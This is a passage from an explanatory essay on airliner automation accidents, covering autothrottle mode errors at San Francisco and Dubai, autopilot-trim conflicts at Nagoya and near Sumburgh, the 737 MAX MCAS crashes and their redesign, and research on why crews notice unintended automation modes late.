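| Selects flight level change below 2,000 feet | THR | The aircraft starts to climb towards the selected altitude of 3,000 feet. |
| Disconnects the autopilot and pulls the throttles to idle | HOLD | The throttles stay at idle and the autothrottle no longer controls speed. |
| Lowers the nose to get back to the path | HOLD | The descent steepens, with the engines still at idle. |

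The plane climbed because the crew had set an altitude of 3,000 feet, a normal precaution in case they had to abandon the landing. The pilot reacted sensibly to the unwanted climb by taking over and cutting the power.

HOLD makes sense in flight level change, a mode that controls speed through pitch, so the autothrottle can leave the throttles where they are. But the autopilot was now off, and the pilot was using pitch to get back to the glide path while still relying on the autothrottle for speed.

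His mistake was a mode error, because pulling back the throttles would have been much less risky in SPD mode. The GCAA's *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), the United Arab Emirates aviation authority's report on the Dubai accident described below, explains that either pilot can move the 777's throttles by hand at any time, and that the autothrottle normally then returns them to the position the active mode calls for. In SPD mode, that position gives whatever thrust will hold the speed. A pilot used to this would expect the autothrottle to do the same after he pulled the throttles back at San Francisco.

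The pilot flying, the monitoring pilot and the observer all failed to notice the change to HOLD. AIN's *Asiana 214* suggests that the monitoring pilot missed the earlier switch to flight level change mode because he was waiting for the speed to drop far enough to extend more flap.

A little later the crew came close to fixing the problem by accident. The pilot flying called for the flight director to be switched off, as the airline's procedure for a visual approach required. AIN reports that switching off both flight directors at the same time would have reset the autothrottle and let it control speed again. The crew evidently did not have both off together, and the same thing had happened at Bangalore.

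The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's badly managed descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing once they knew they were too low and slow. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, along with inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, and said these "increased the likelihood of mode error" (full wording reproduced on airliners.gr). The board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

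NTSB staff also pointed to a lack of practice. In their slides, *Operational Factors*, they noted that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible and that its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. They judged that the pilot flying was experienced but "lacked critical flying skills". This matters because misunderstanding HOLD explains why he expected the automation to maintain his speed, but not why he and his colleagues failed to check it on final approach.

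An anonymous pilot wrote in *NTSB update on Asiana 214*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, that the same thing had happened to a regulator's crew during a certification flight on the Boeing 787, which used the same logic. The pilot said Boeing rejected the resulting recommendations because it considered its manuals clear enough. A forum post is weak evidence of what Boeing decided, but the NTSB's finding on documentation directly contradicts the view that the manuals were clear enough.

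### Emirates 521

On 3 August 2016, the crew of an Emirates Boeing 777 tried to abandon a landing at Dubai and thought they had commanded full power. The aircraft climbed to 85 feet, then sank back onto the runway with its wheels retracting. All 300 people on board survived, but a firefighter died when a fuel tank exploded.

The commander was flying the landing by hand with the autothrottle on. Just above the runway, the wind shifted from a tailwind to a headwind, raising the airspeed by 12 knots in about four seconds, and the aircraft floated. He judged that it would not touch down within the proper zone and decided to go around, which means climbing away to try the landing again. He pressed the takeoff/go-around switch on one of the throttles. In the air, this makes the autothrottle advance the throttles for a climb.

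But the right wheels had touched the runway about four seconds earlier, and neither pilot had realised. The switch does nothing when the radio height is below 2 feet and either the landing gear senses weight on the wheels or three seconds have passed. Boeing told the investigators that this prevents pilots from accidentally triggering a go-around during or after touchdown, which could send an aircraft off the runway. The FAA likewise advises that an automatic go-around after touchdown is not "required or appropriate".

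| Time (UTC) | Radio height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:37:05 | 54 | 159 | The aircraft crosses the start of the runway. |
| 08:37:08 | 25 | 158 | The thrust annunciation changes to IDLE for landing. |
| 08:37:16 | On runway | 161 | The right main wheels touch down. |
| About 08:37:20 | On runway | | The commander presses the go-around switch. The annunciation stays at IDLE. |
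| 08:37:23 | Lifting off | 153 | The aircraft leaves the runway. |
| 08:37:29 | 77 | 135 | The co-pilot confirms that the landing gear is coming up. |
| 08:37:31 | 85 | 131 | The aircraft stops climbing. |
| 08:37:34 | Below 67 | | The commander calls for the windshear escape procedure. The annunciation changes to THR. |
| 08:37:35 | | 128 | The commander pushes the throttles fully forward. A low airspeed warning sounds. |
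| 08:37:38 | On runway | 124 | The rear fuselage hits the runway. |

The aircraft climbed at first by converting speed into height. Slowing from 153 to 131 knots releases enough energy, in principle, to lift an aircraft nearly 280 feet (the difference in V²/2g). It gained only 85 feet, and most of the remaining energy went into overcoming drag. The climb also made the go-around appear to be working. The co-pilot checked that the vertical speed was positive and said so. He then dealt with a radio call from the tower and changed the selected altitude. The commander was concentrating on the aircraft's pitch. He said later that his hand had been on the throttles throughout, but he could not remember whether they had moved.

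Pressing the switch was another mode error, although the crew misunderstood the state of the aircraft rather than the automation. They believed they were still airborne, in which case the switch would have worked. According to the logic Boeing supplied, the switch became active again as soon as the aircraft was more than 2 feet above the runway. A second press soon after lift-off should therefore have commanded thrust, but the crew had no reason to try again because they thought the first press had worked.

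Their training had given them little reason to doubt that the switch would work. The commander had flown 54 go-arounds in the simulator, and all the normal ones began above 50 feet. He had once practised a go-around after touchdown, but with the autothrottle and flight directors off. According to SKYbrary, instructors told pilots before the exercise that they would need to advance the throttles by hand. Pilots therefore learned to fly the manoeuvre without the autothrottle, but not that the switch stops working after touchdown even when the autothrottle is on. The co-pilot had not done the exercise.

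The official causes, quoted in AeroInside's *Emirates B773 at Dubai on Aug 3rd 2016, long landing*, were that the engines stayed at idle until the last three seconds and that the crew did not scan their instruments effectively. According to Arabian Business, the investigators also criticised air traffic control for not passing on a windshear report from a crew that had just landed. Better warning might have prepared the pilots for a difficult landing, but they would not have learned from it that the switch was inactive.

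### Why low-speed protection did not help

An autothrottle could add thrust whenever the speed gets too low. But it also has to let the aircraft slow down for landing, so designers need to turn this protection off at some point. The 777's protection had another gap at San Francisco. *NTSB update on Asiana 214* quotes questions from the NTSB's hearing, where investigators asked a witness why flight level change had no automatic thrust protection and whether a design that allowed this, with the autothrottle in HOLD, was "error-tolerant".

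Warnings can fill some of these gaps, but only if they come early enough. On the Turkish 737, the cues before the stick shaker were all visual. The shaker started at 107 knots, just above the aircraft's stalling speed of about 105. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators study an audible low-speed warning and make it mandatory if it worked.

The Emirates aircraft had an audible warning, but it came only three seconds before impact. The aircraft never stalled, but it was too low and slow to keep flying without thrust, and its engines needed time to produce it. The 777's autothrottle takes about five seconds at its fastest to move the throttles through their full range. The commander moved them faster by hand, but the engines had only begun to respond when the aircraft hit the runway. A warning based on the approach to a stall would therefore also have come too late.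 An alert that the throttles were still at idle after the go-around command could have come much sooner.

### Faults and design changes

Only the Turkish accident involved a technical fault, which was in the altimeter. Tests showed that the autothrottle had responded to the false height as designed. At San Francisco the pilot's own inputs put the autothrottle in HOLD, and at Dubai the landing gear had correctly sensed the runway.

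This limits how much a technical fix for the Turkish case could help in the others. Boeing already had such a fix. From 2006, new 737s with a Rockwell Collins autothrottle had software that compared the two radio heights and blocked the landing mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. The accident aircraft and about 1,200 others had an older Smiths autothrottle that could not run the software. No regulator had required the update for the aircraft that could.

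After the crash, Boeing told crews to watch their airspeed and mode annunciations closely, and began studying whether it could add the comparison to the older system. The Board found in tests that the comparison did not always prevent the mode from engaging. It also found that the Rockwell Collins software, contrary to its design, could act on heights the altimeter had marked as unusable. The Board asked the FAA and its European counterpart to make sure the autothrottle's response to false heights was corrected.

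The NTSB's staff said the FAA had responded to the Asiana accident by encouraging airlines to let crews fly by hand more often and by introducing new training requirements. These measures addressed pilots rather than the autothrottle. After the Dubai accident, the GCAA listed safety measures already taken by Emirates, the airport, air traffic control and the GCAA itself, and made further recommendations to Boeing and the FAA. Removing the lockout on the go-around switch would bring back the danger it was meant to prevent, an aircraft accelerating when its crew is trying to stop. A safer change would be to keep the lockout but tell the crew clearly when they press the switch while it is locked out.

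## Automation that works against the pilot's inputs

In the accidents at Amsterdam, San Francisco and Dubai, neither a pilot nor the automation was controlling the speed. It can be just as dangerous when a pilot and an automatic system both move the control surfaces on the aircraft's tail, but for different purposes.

An airliner's tail has two sets of surfaces that control pitch. The elevators are hinged panels at the back, which the pilot moves by pushing or pulling the control column. They are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing that also tilts. Pilots call adjusting the stabiliser "trimming". A pilot who has to keep pushing to hold the nose down can trim nose-down until they no longer need to push. The pilot trims with switches on the control wheel, and the autopilot trims by itself.

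The stabiliser is the more powerful of the two. Suppose that one degree of stabiliser has r times the effect of one degree of elevator. To cancel a stabiliser movement of Δs, the pilot needs an elevator movement of:

Δe = r × Δs

If r were 2, for example, it would take 14 degrees of elevator to offset 7 degrees of stabiliser. The elevator therefore tends to reach its limit first. Until it does, the aircraft may go roughly where the pilot wants, but the pilot needs increasing force to hold the column.

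### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya at night with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) partly attributes this to the lever's design, which allowed a pilot to trigger it while moving the throttles normally. Thrust increased, the flight director switched to go-around mode, and the aircraft levelled off above the glide path. The captain noticed at once and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode.

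Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, though the commission could not establish which one. It thought the pilots probably hoped to return to the glide path by selecting LAND mode, in which the autopilot follows the radio beams to the runway. But go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots trimmed for a climb while the first officer pushed the column forward to land.

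| Time (UTC) | Altitude (feet) | Stabiliser (nose-up) | Elevator (nose-down) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | 1,070 | 5.3° | 0–1° | The first officer triggers the go-around lever. |
| 11:14:18 | 1,040 | 5.3° | 3.5° | One of the pilots engages both autopilots. |
| About 11:14:36 | 880 | 12.3° | 8.5° | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit. |
| 11:14:49 | 700 | 12.3° | | The first officer disengages the autopilots. |
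| 11:14:57 | 570 | 12.3° | 9.9° | An automatic protection increases thrust. |
| 11:15:03 | 500 | 12.3° | Near its limit | The captain takes over. |
| 11:15:11 | 600 | 12.3° | | The captain decides to go around and adds thrust. |
| 11:15:31 | 1,730 | 7.4° | | The aircraft has stalled and begins to dive. |
| 11:15:45 | 0 | | | Impact. |

The captain warned twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, so the crew had read the annunciation but did not know how to get out of the mode. Pressing the LAND button had no effect because a pilot first had to select both another vertical mode and another lateral mode. The manual was misleading about this. A pilot who followed it and selected only a vertical mode would see GO AROUND disappear from the display while part of the function remained active.

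Pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilots either. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a force of 15 kilograms (33 pounds) would have done so in any mode except land and go-around. In those two modes the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser. Airbus intended this override to protect against a misbehaving autopilot. The manual explained that purpose but cautioned pilots against overriding the autopilot. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought a pilot could easily read the manual as both recommending and prohibiting an override.

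The first officer disengaged the autopilots about half a minute after they had engaged, but this left the stabiliser where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. A protection against stalling then increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up because the A300's engines hang below the wings. A similar protection had activated at Bangalore, too late to help. The captain took over at Nagoya without knowing the stabiliser's position, and the full thrust he later selected for the go-around raised the nose further. The pitch reached about 53 degrees before the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

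An alarm for stabiliser movement might have told the crew what was happening. Airbus had fitted one during development, known as the "whooler", which worked in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator asked for it to sound less during automatic landings, so Airbus silenced it whenever an autopilot was in command. The remaining cues were two indicators and the trim wheels beside the pilots' seats, which were hard to see in a dark cockpit.

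Three crews had already got into the same conflict and survived. In the worst case, near Moscow in 1991, an Airbus A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots, and climbed steeply and dived four times before the crew recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing on the column. Airbus labelled the change "Recommended", so China Airlines decided to make it whenever a flight control computer next needed repair, and none needed repair before the accident.

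The commission simulated the stabiliser's movement and found that the computers had worked as designed. It believed that the 1993 modification would have prevented the conflict, and the French authorities made it compulsory in August 1994. According to the FAA, the original design was based on the assumption that crews would not keep pushing or pulling for long while the autopilot was engaged.

### The Loganair incident near Sumburgh

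Twenty years later, another crew did exactly that in an aircraft with much the same autopilot logic. On 15 December 2014, lightning struck a Loganair Saab 2000, a twin-propeller airliner with 33 people on board, at 2,000 feet near Sumburgh in Shetland. The autopilot stayed engaged and was holding altitude, but the commander took the controls and pulled the nose up.

He had probably assumed that lightning would disconnect the autopilot. Flight Safety Australia (2018) reports that he had only 143 hours on the Saab 2000, and that a training exercise on his previous type, the Saab 340, had included a lightning strike that disconnected the autopilot. Both pilots later remembered hearing the disconnection warning, but the flight recorder showed that the autopilot was still engaged.

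The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016) describes the next two and a half minutes. The commander pulled back on the column, the aircraft climbed, and the autopilot trimmed nose-down to bring it back to 2,000 feet. Overpowering the autopilot took about 25 pounds of extra force. Pilots rarely feel this resistance, and the commander may have taken it for lightning damage to the controls. He and the co-pilot pressed their trim switches, which had no effect while the autopilot was on. They also tried an emergency trim system, but it worked only if the aircraft had detected certain failures, and there were none.

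By 4,000 feet the pilots were pulling with more than 80 pounds of force, the column was almost fully back, and the trim was almost fully nose-down. The nose dropped, and the aircraft dived at up to 9,500 feet per minute and reached 330 knots, 80 above its limit.

An air data computer then malfunctioned and briefly sent invalid data, which disconnected the autopilot. The pilots' trim switches began to work, and the aircraft came out of the dive at 1,100 feet above the sea. Without the fault, the autopilot would have stayed connected until the nose was 17 degrees below the horizon, instead of disconnecting at 10 degrees. At that rate of descent, the aircraft could have lost most of its remaining height in a few more seconds.

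The Saab's autopilot had three features that together made this possible:

- Force on the column moved the elevators but did not disconnect the autopilot.
- The autopilot could trim against the pilot.
- The pilot's trim switches neither moved the trim nor disconnected the autopilot.

The A300 at Nagoya had all three. Of the 22 airliner types the AAIB surveyed, only the Saab 2000 still had them. With a force threshold of 25 pounds, its autopilot would have disconnected about 20 seconds after the strike, at 2,200 feet.

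Saab defended the design, arguing that letting the trim switches disconnect the autopilot would cause more accidental disconnections, and that a crew this disoriented might have done worse without the autopilot. The first argument is reasonable in principle, but the AAIB knew of no serious incidents caused by autopilots that disconnect under force. Nobody could document why the aircraft worked this way. Saab and the autopilot's manufacturer each attributed the decision to disable the trim switches to the other.

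The Swedish accident investigation authority also objected to a redesign. In comments appended to the report, SHK (2016) wrote that the aircraft and its systems had "behaved as designed and expected". It noted that the crew had not acted on repeated cautions, and concluded that the remedy was training. The AAIB concluded instead that if two qualified pilots did not act on the cautions in an emergency, designers could not rely on cautions to contain the hazard.

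The European regulator, EASA, at first thought that making the autopilot disconnect in response to force on the control column would be out of proportion to the problem. It later ordered a simpler change. According to the Federal Register (2019), Saab rewired the autopilot so that it disconnects when a pilot uses the main trim switches. This change would have disconnected the autopilot near Sumburgh if the commander was pressing those switches early on, as he remembered.

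The wider rule is still disputed. Current standards say that an autopilot must not create a hazard when the crew overrides it, but EASA's guidance lets manufacturers meet this with an alert and a procedure. In *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO*, a record of regulators' responses updated in July 2024, the AAIB rated that answer "Not Adequate" because it would allow another autopilot with the same three features.

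### What MCAS was for

In both cases the pilots could have ended the conflict early by pressing the autopilot's disconnect button. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, the automatic system that moved the stabiliser worked only when the autopilot was off.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that these pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was high. This is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if it gets too large. Boeing changed some of the aircraft's aerodynamics and added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle acceptably in this condition.

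The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original logic of MCAS, which activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It then trimmed the stabiliser nose-down, and trimmed it back once the angle had fallen. Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds. When the company extended it to low speeds in 2016, it also raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect at lower speeds.

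The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a single false reading could set it off.

The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. This made some sense in a real approach to a stall, because a pilot might have trimmed the wrong way. But when a sensor was stuck at a high value, each correction by the pilots allowed MCAS to activate again.

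MCAS also bypassed an older safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. Boeing disabled this cutoff for MCAS because pilots would normally reach a high angle of attack by pulling back, and MCAS had to work while they did so.

Most pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first accident. Boeing had left it out of their manual's description of the flight controls. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, records that Boeing also rejected an indicator light for it. The company wanted 737 pilots to be able to convert to the MAX without simulator training, and a prominent new flight control function could have put that at risk.

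### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. Indonesia's final report found that a repair company had probably miscalibrated it. The captain's stick shaker came on at takeoff and stayed on for the whole flight, and the left airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with those on the right. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds.

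The crew corrected this and several more activations before the captain disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with the two cutout switches. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed by hand with the wheel beside their seats and landed safely at Jakarta. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer.

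A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. The stick shaker came on at takeoff again, and MCAS trimmed nose-down once the flaps were up. The crew extended the flaps, which deactivated MCAS for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times. The pilots countered it with their trim switches each time, but not fully in the last few cycles. They never used the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

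Nine days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a false angle of attack, including repeated nose-down trimming. The FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The directive did not name MCAS, but Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had access to information that neither Lion Air crew had received.

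That flight took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker came on, and the left airspeed and altitude again disagreed with the right. With the flaps up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain partly reversed this with his trim switches. About five seconds after he stopped, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. He cancelled the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the recorded data, then used them.

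The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up, and the first officer reported that the manual trim wheel was not working. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating, which made the wheel harder to turn.

About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric inputs that trimmed the nose up, which could only have worked if the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

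### The pilot in the safety assessment

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It classified this hazard as "major", a category less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", for rare failures that might increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. The classification depended on how quickly and correctly pilots would respond. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to make assumptions about that, and the company told the NTSB that it used them for all its aircraft.

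| Boeing's assumption | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| Pilots easily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls. | The stick shaker and conflicting instruments came first, and MCAS activated later. |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength. | The crew of Lion Air 610 dealt with more than 20 activations. The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling after switching off the trim. |
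| Pilots immediately trim away any heavy force on the column. | Pilots on both accident flights trimmed, but not always fully, and MCAS activated again five seconds after they stopped. |
| Pilots carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. | The crew that landed safely did so after several activations, the crew of Lion Air 610 did not, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the trim with the nose still heavy. |

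Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt the force on the column, saw the trim wheel turn and saw the nose go down. But Boeing did not simulate a failed sensor, so its test pilots had only one problem to diagnose. The crews in the accidents also had to deal with the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments at the same time.

The assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise a "continuous" nose-down movement as a runaway. In the accidents, the movement stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, then resumed a few seconds later, so a crew could reasonably think the trim was responding to them.

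The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. The three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The agency had only three flights and preliminary reports to work from, but its criticism does not depend on how often pilots would fail, because Boeing had not tested the situation that a failed sensor would create. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure added that one of Boeing's test pilots had found a ten-second delay in responding to MCAS "catastrophic".

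### Whether MCAS worked as designed

MCAS followed its code on both accident flights. The measured angle of attack was above the threshold, the flaps were up, and the autopilot was off, so the software trimmed nose-down. In this respect the accidents resemble the loss of the Nord 262 off Los Angeles, where sound logic acted on false data. They are less like Nagoya, where the data were correct but the automation was in a mode that did not suit the landing.

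The software did what its programmers had specified, but the House committee found that MCAS did not meet Boeing's own design requirements. These included requirements that MCAS not interfere unacceptably with the pilot's control of the aircraft or with recovery from a dive. On the accident flights it did both.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the MAX had followed the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The second crash strengthens that argument because it happened after the FAA and Boeing had warned pilots about the hazard.

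### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading, and described the situation as unrecoverable. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, which had taken part in the investigation, agreed that MCAS had played a central role but objected that the report contained too little about the crew.

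The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor management of thrust. In its view, pilots who followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. It also faulted the airline for not preparing its crews to follow the guidance issued after the Lion Air accident. The BEA focused on the period before MCAS first activated. It noted that the crew had not followed the procedures for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed, and that the captain had repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot, which those procedures ruled out.

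The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the failure to an electrical fault that began in production, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

The Americans and French have the stronger argument on one narrow point, that the aircraft was recoverable. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight had landed safely with less information, although their sensor error was smaller and their speed lower. The Ethiopian captain had also shown that his electric trim could cancel a full MCAS activation. If he had kept trimming until the column felt light, and then used the cutout switches, he would not have needed the manual wheel to correct a large trim error at high speed.

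However, the guidance did not make that sequence prominent. The runaway stabiliser procedure told pilots to use the cutout switches and then trim by hand. A note in the FAA's directive said they "can" relieve the force with electric trim first, which reads as an option. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches amid a stick shaker and conflicting instruments, but missed this step. Their handling of the thrust is harder to excuse, since the procedure called for disengaging the autothrottle and the overspeed warning was sounding.

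The NTSB's comments on the crew are compatible with its 2019 criticism of Boeing. A pilot may be able to recover the aircraft, but that recovery can still be too uncertain for a manufacturer to rely on in its safety case.

### The redesign

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS in three main ways:

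1. The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight.
2. MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, even if the pilots trim in the meantime.
3. The software limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that the pilots can always control the pitch of the aircraft with the column alone.

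The sensors differed by about 20 or 59 degrees on each of the three flights, so the first change would have prevented MCAS from activating on any of them. It would not help if both sensors gave the same false reading, for example because ice had frozen both in place. In that case the other two changes would still limit MCAS's effect.

When the data are doubtful, the redesign disables MCAS and gives up the modest improvement in handling that Boeing added it to provide. EASA tested the MAX in flight without MCAS and reported in January 2021 that the aircraft remained stable. Boeing also activated an alert that appears when the two sensors disagree. The original software had displayed it only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines had not.

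## Why crews notice late

On the Turkish Airlines 737, both pilots' displays showed RETARD for well over a minute, but the crew reacted only when the control columns began to shake.

Crews often notice an unintended mode late, even though the mode annunciation changes as soon as the mode does. One reason is that the aircraft often flies the same way at first as it would in the intended mode. In cruise, an aircraft in a VNAV mode that will start the descent by itself flies just like one in a VNAV mode that won't, until it reaches the top of descent. At Amsterdam, idle thrust looked right at first whether or not the autothrottle was going to add power again. During this time, the annunciation may be the only sign of a problem.

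Crews may not notice even after the aircraft starts doing something they did not intend. At Strasbourg, neither pilot mentioned that the aircraft was descending at almost four times the planned rate. An explanation of late discovery therefore has to cover both why crews miss the annunciation and why they are slow to make sense of the aircraft's behaviour.

### Available data and observability

Woods and Sarter distinguish between available data and observability. Data are available if they appear somewhere in the cockpit. Observability is how easily the crew can work out from the data what the automation is doing and what it will do next. A designer can truthfully tell a surprised pilot that the information was on the display, even if using it would have taken several steps of reasoning.

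Airline pilots often have to combine information from several places to work out what the automation is doing. In the 737-300 that Sarter and Woods studied, the active mode appeared on one display, the programmed route on another and the target values on the control panel. The mode display might name a vertical navigation (VNAV) mode without showing the computer's target altitude.

Some data mean little unless the pilot already expects a particular value. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) gives the example of a pilot who sets the altimeter to an air pressure of 30.22 inches of mercury when the correct figure is 29.22. The aircraft is then about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows. The wrong setting is in plain view, but 30.22 is an ordinary pressure. A pilot who has followed the destination's weather reports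 will expect something near 29.2 and has a chance of catching the error. For this reason, the paper describes monitoring as making sense of the situation, with the pilot's expectations guiding where to look.

A missing symbol is especially easy to overlook. Sarter and Woods cut off the glide path signal at about 3,000 feet while pilots were flying an approach in a 737-300 trainer. The glide path indication and the flight director bars disappeared from the main display, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. The only warning flag was on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the main display. A normal approach from that height lasts about four minutes. The researchers observed these delays but did not time them precisely.

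Feedback can also mislead. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330. The autopilot and autothrottle disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It crashed, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA's final report (2012), the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The computers rejected angle-of-attack data when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without those data they could not generate the warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot did so, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

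A pilot could easily have concluded from this that lowering the nose was causing the stall. It is hard to say how much the effect contributed, because the crew had already failed to respond to almost a minute of uninterrupted warning. But it removed one of the clearest cues that lowering the nose was the right response.

### Silent compensation

An autopilot can hide a growing problem by correcting for it. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can conceal a fault this way until the fault is too large to control.

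A simple model shows why the trouble seems to come from nowhere. Let d be the disturbance, such as the tendency of a failed engine to turn the aircraft, and let u be the autopilot's correction, which cannot exceed some limit u_max. What the crew can see in the aircraft's path is the part left over:

- While d is below u_max, the autopilot sets u equal to d, and nothing is left over.
- When d exceeds u_max, the remainder is d − u_max, and the aircraft begins to deviate.
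- If the pilot disconnects the autopilot and its correction disappears, the pilot suddenly faces the whole of d.

The crew of China Airlines flight 006 ran into this problem over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. Their Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet when the outermost engine on the right lost power. A pilot flying by hand would have used the rudder to counter the uneven thrust, but the autopilot did not control the rudder. It kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel to the left. The speed fell while the crew worked on the engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet, and two people were seriously injured.

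The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine, his failure to monitor the instruments and his reliance on the autopilot. Donald Norman used the same incident to argue for better feedback. He suggested that a human co-pilot holding the wheel that far over would have mentioned it. Both points can be true, because the turned wheel was in front of the pilots, but they had to notice its position and work out what it meant while dealing with a failed engine.

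The autopilot at Amsterdam also compensated for a growing problem. Lift is proportional to the lift coefficient times the square of the speed, and the coefficient rises with the angle of attack until the wing approaches a stall. As the speed fell from 144 to 107 knots, the autopilot had to raise the nose enough to increase the lift coefficient by a factor of (144/107)², or about 1.8, to keep the same lift. A pilot watching the glide path indication would have seen a good approach, because the autopilot was using up the margin above the stall to maintain it. The pilots at Nagoya and Sumburgh did feel resistance in the column, but the autopilot had moved the trim a long way before they understood what it was doing.

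### Where pilots look

Researchers have used eye trackers in simulators to measure how often pilots look at the mode annunciation. The best-known study, which Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007, used a Boeing 747-400 simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter played the other pilot, and the flight included changes of runway, altitude and speed that affected the automation. Afterwards, the pilots took a test of their understanding of the automation.

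*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main flight display and 25% at the navigation display. On the main display, they looked mostly at speed, attitude, altitude and vertical speed. They spent only 2.5% of their time looking at the mode annunciation, and their glances at it averaged 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the display.

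A small share of time isn't necessarily a problem, since a pilot can read a short label quickly. What matters more is whether pilots look when the mode changes. Mumaw and colleagues report how often the pilots had not looked at the annunciation within 20 seconds of a change:

| Type of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the mode | 34% |
| The automation changed the mode, and the pilot probably expected it | 31% |
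| The automation changed the mode, and the pilot was less likely to expect it | 40% |

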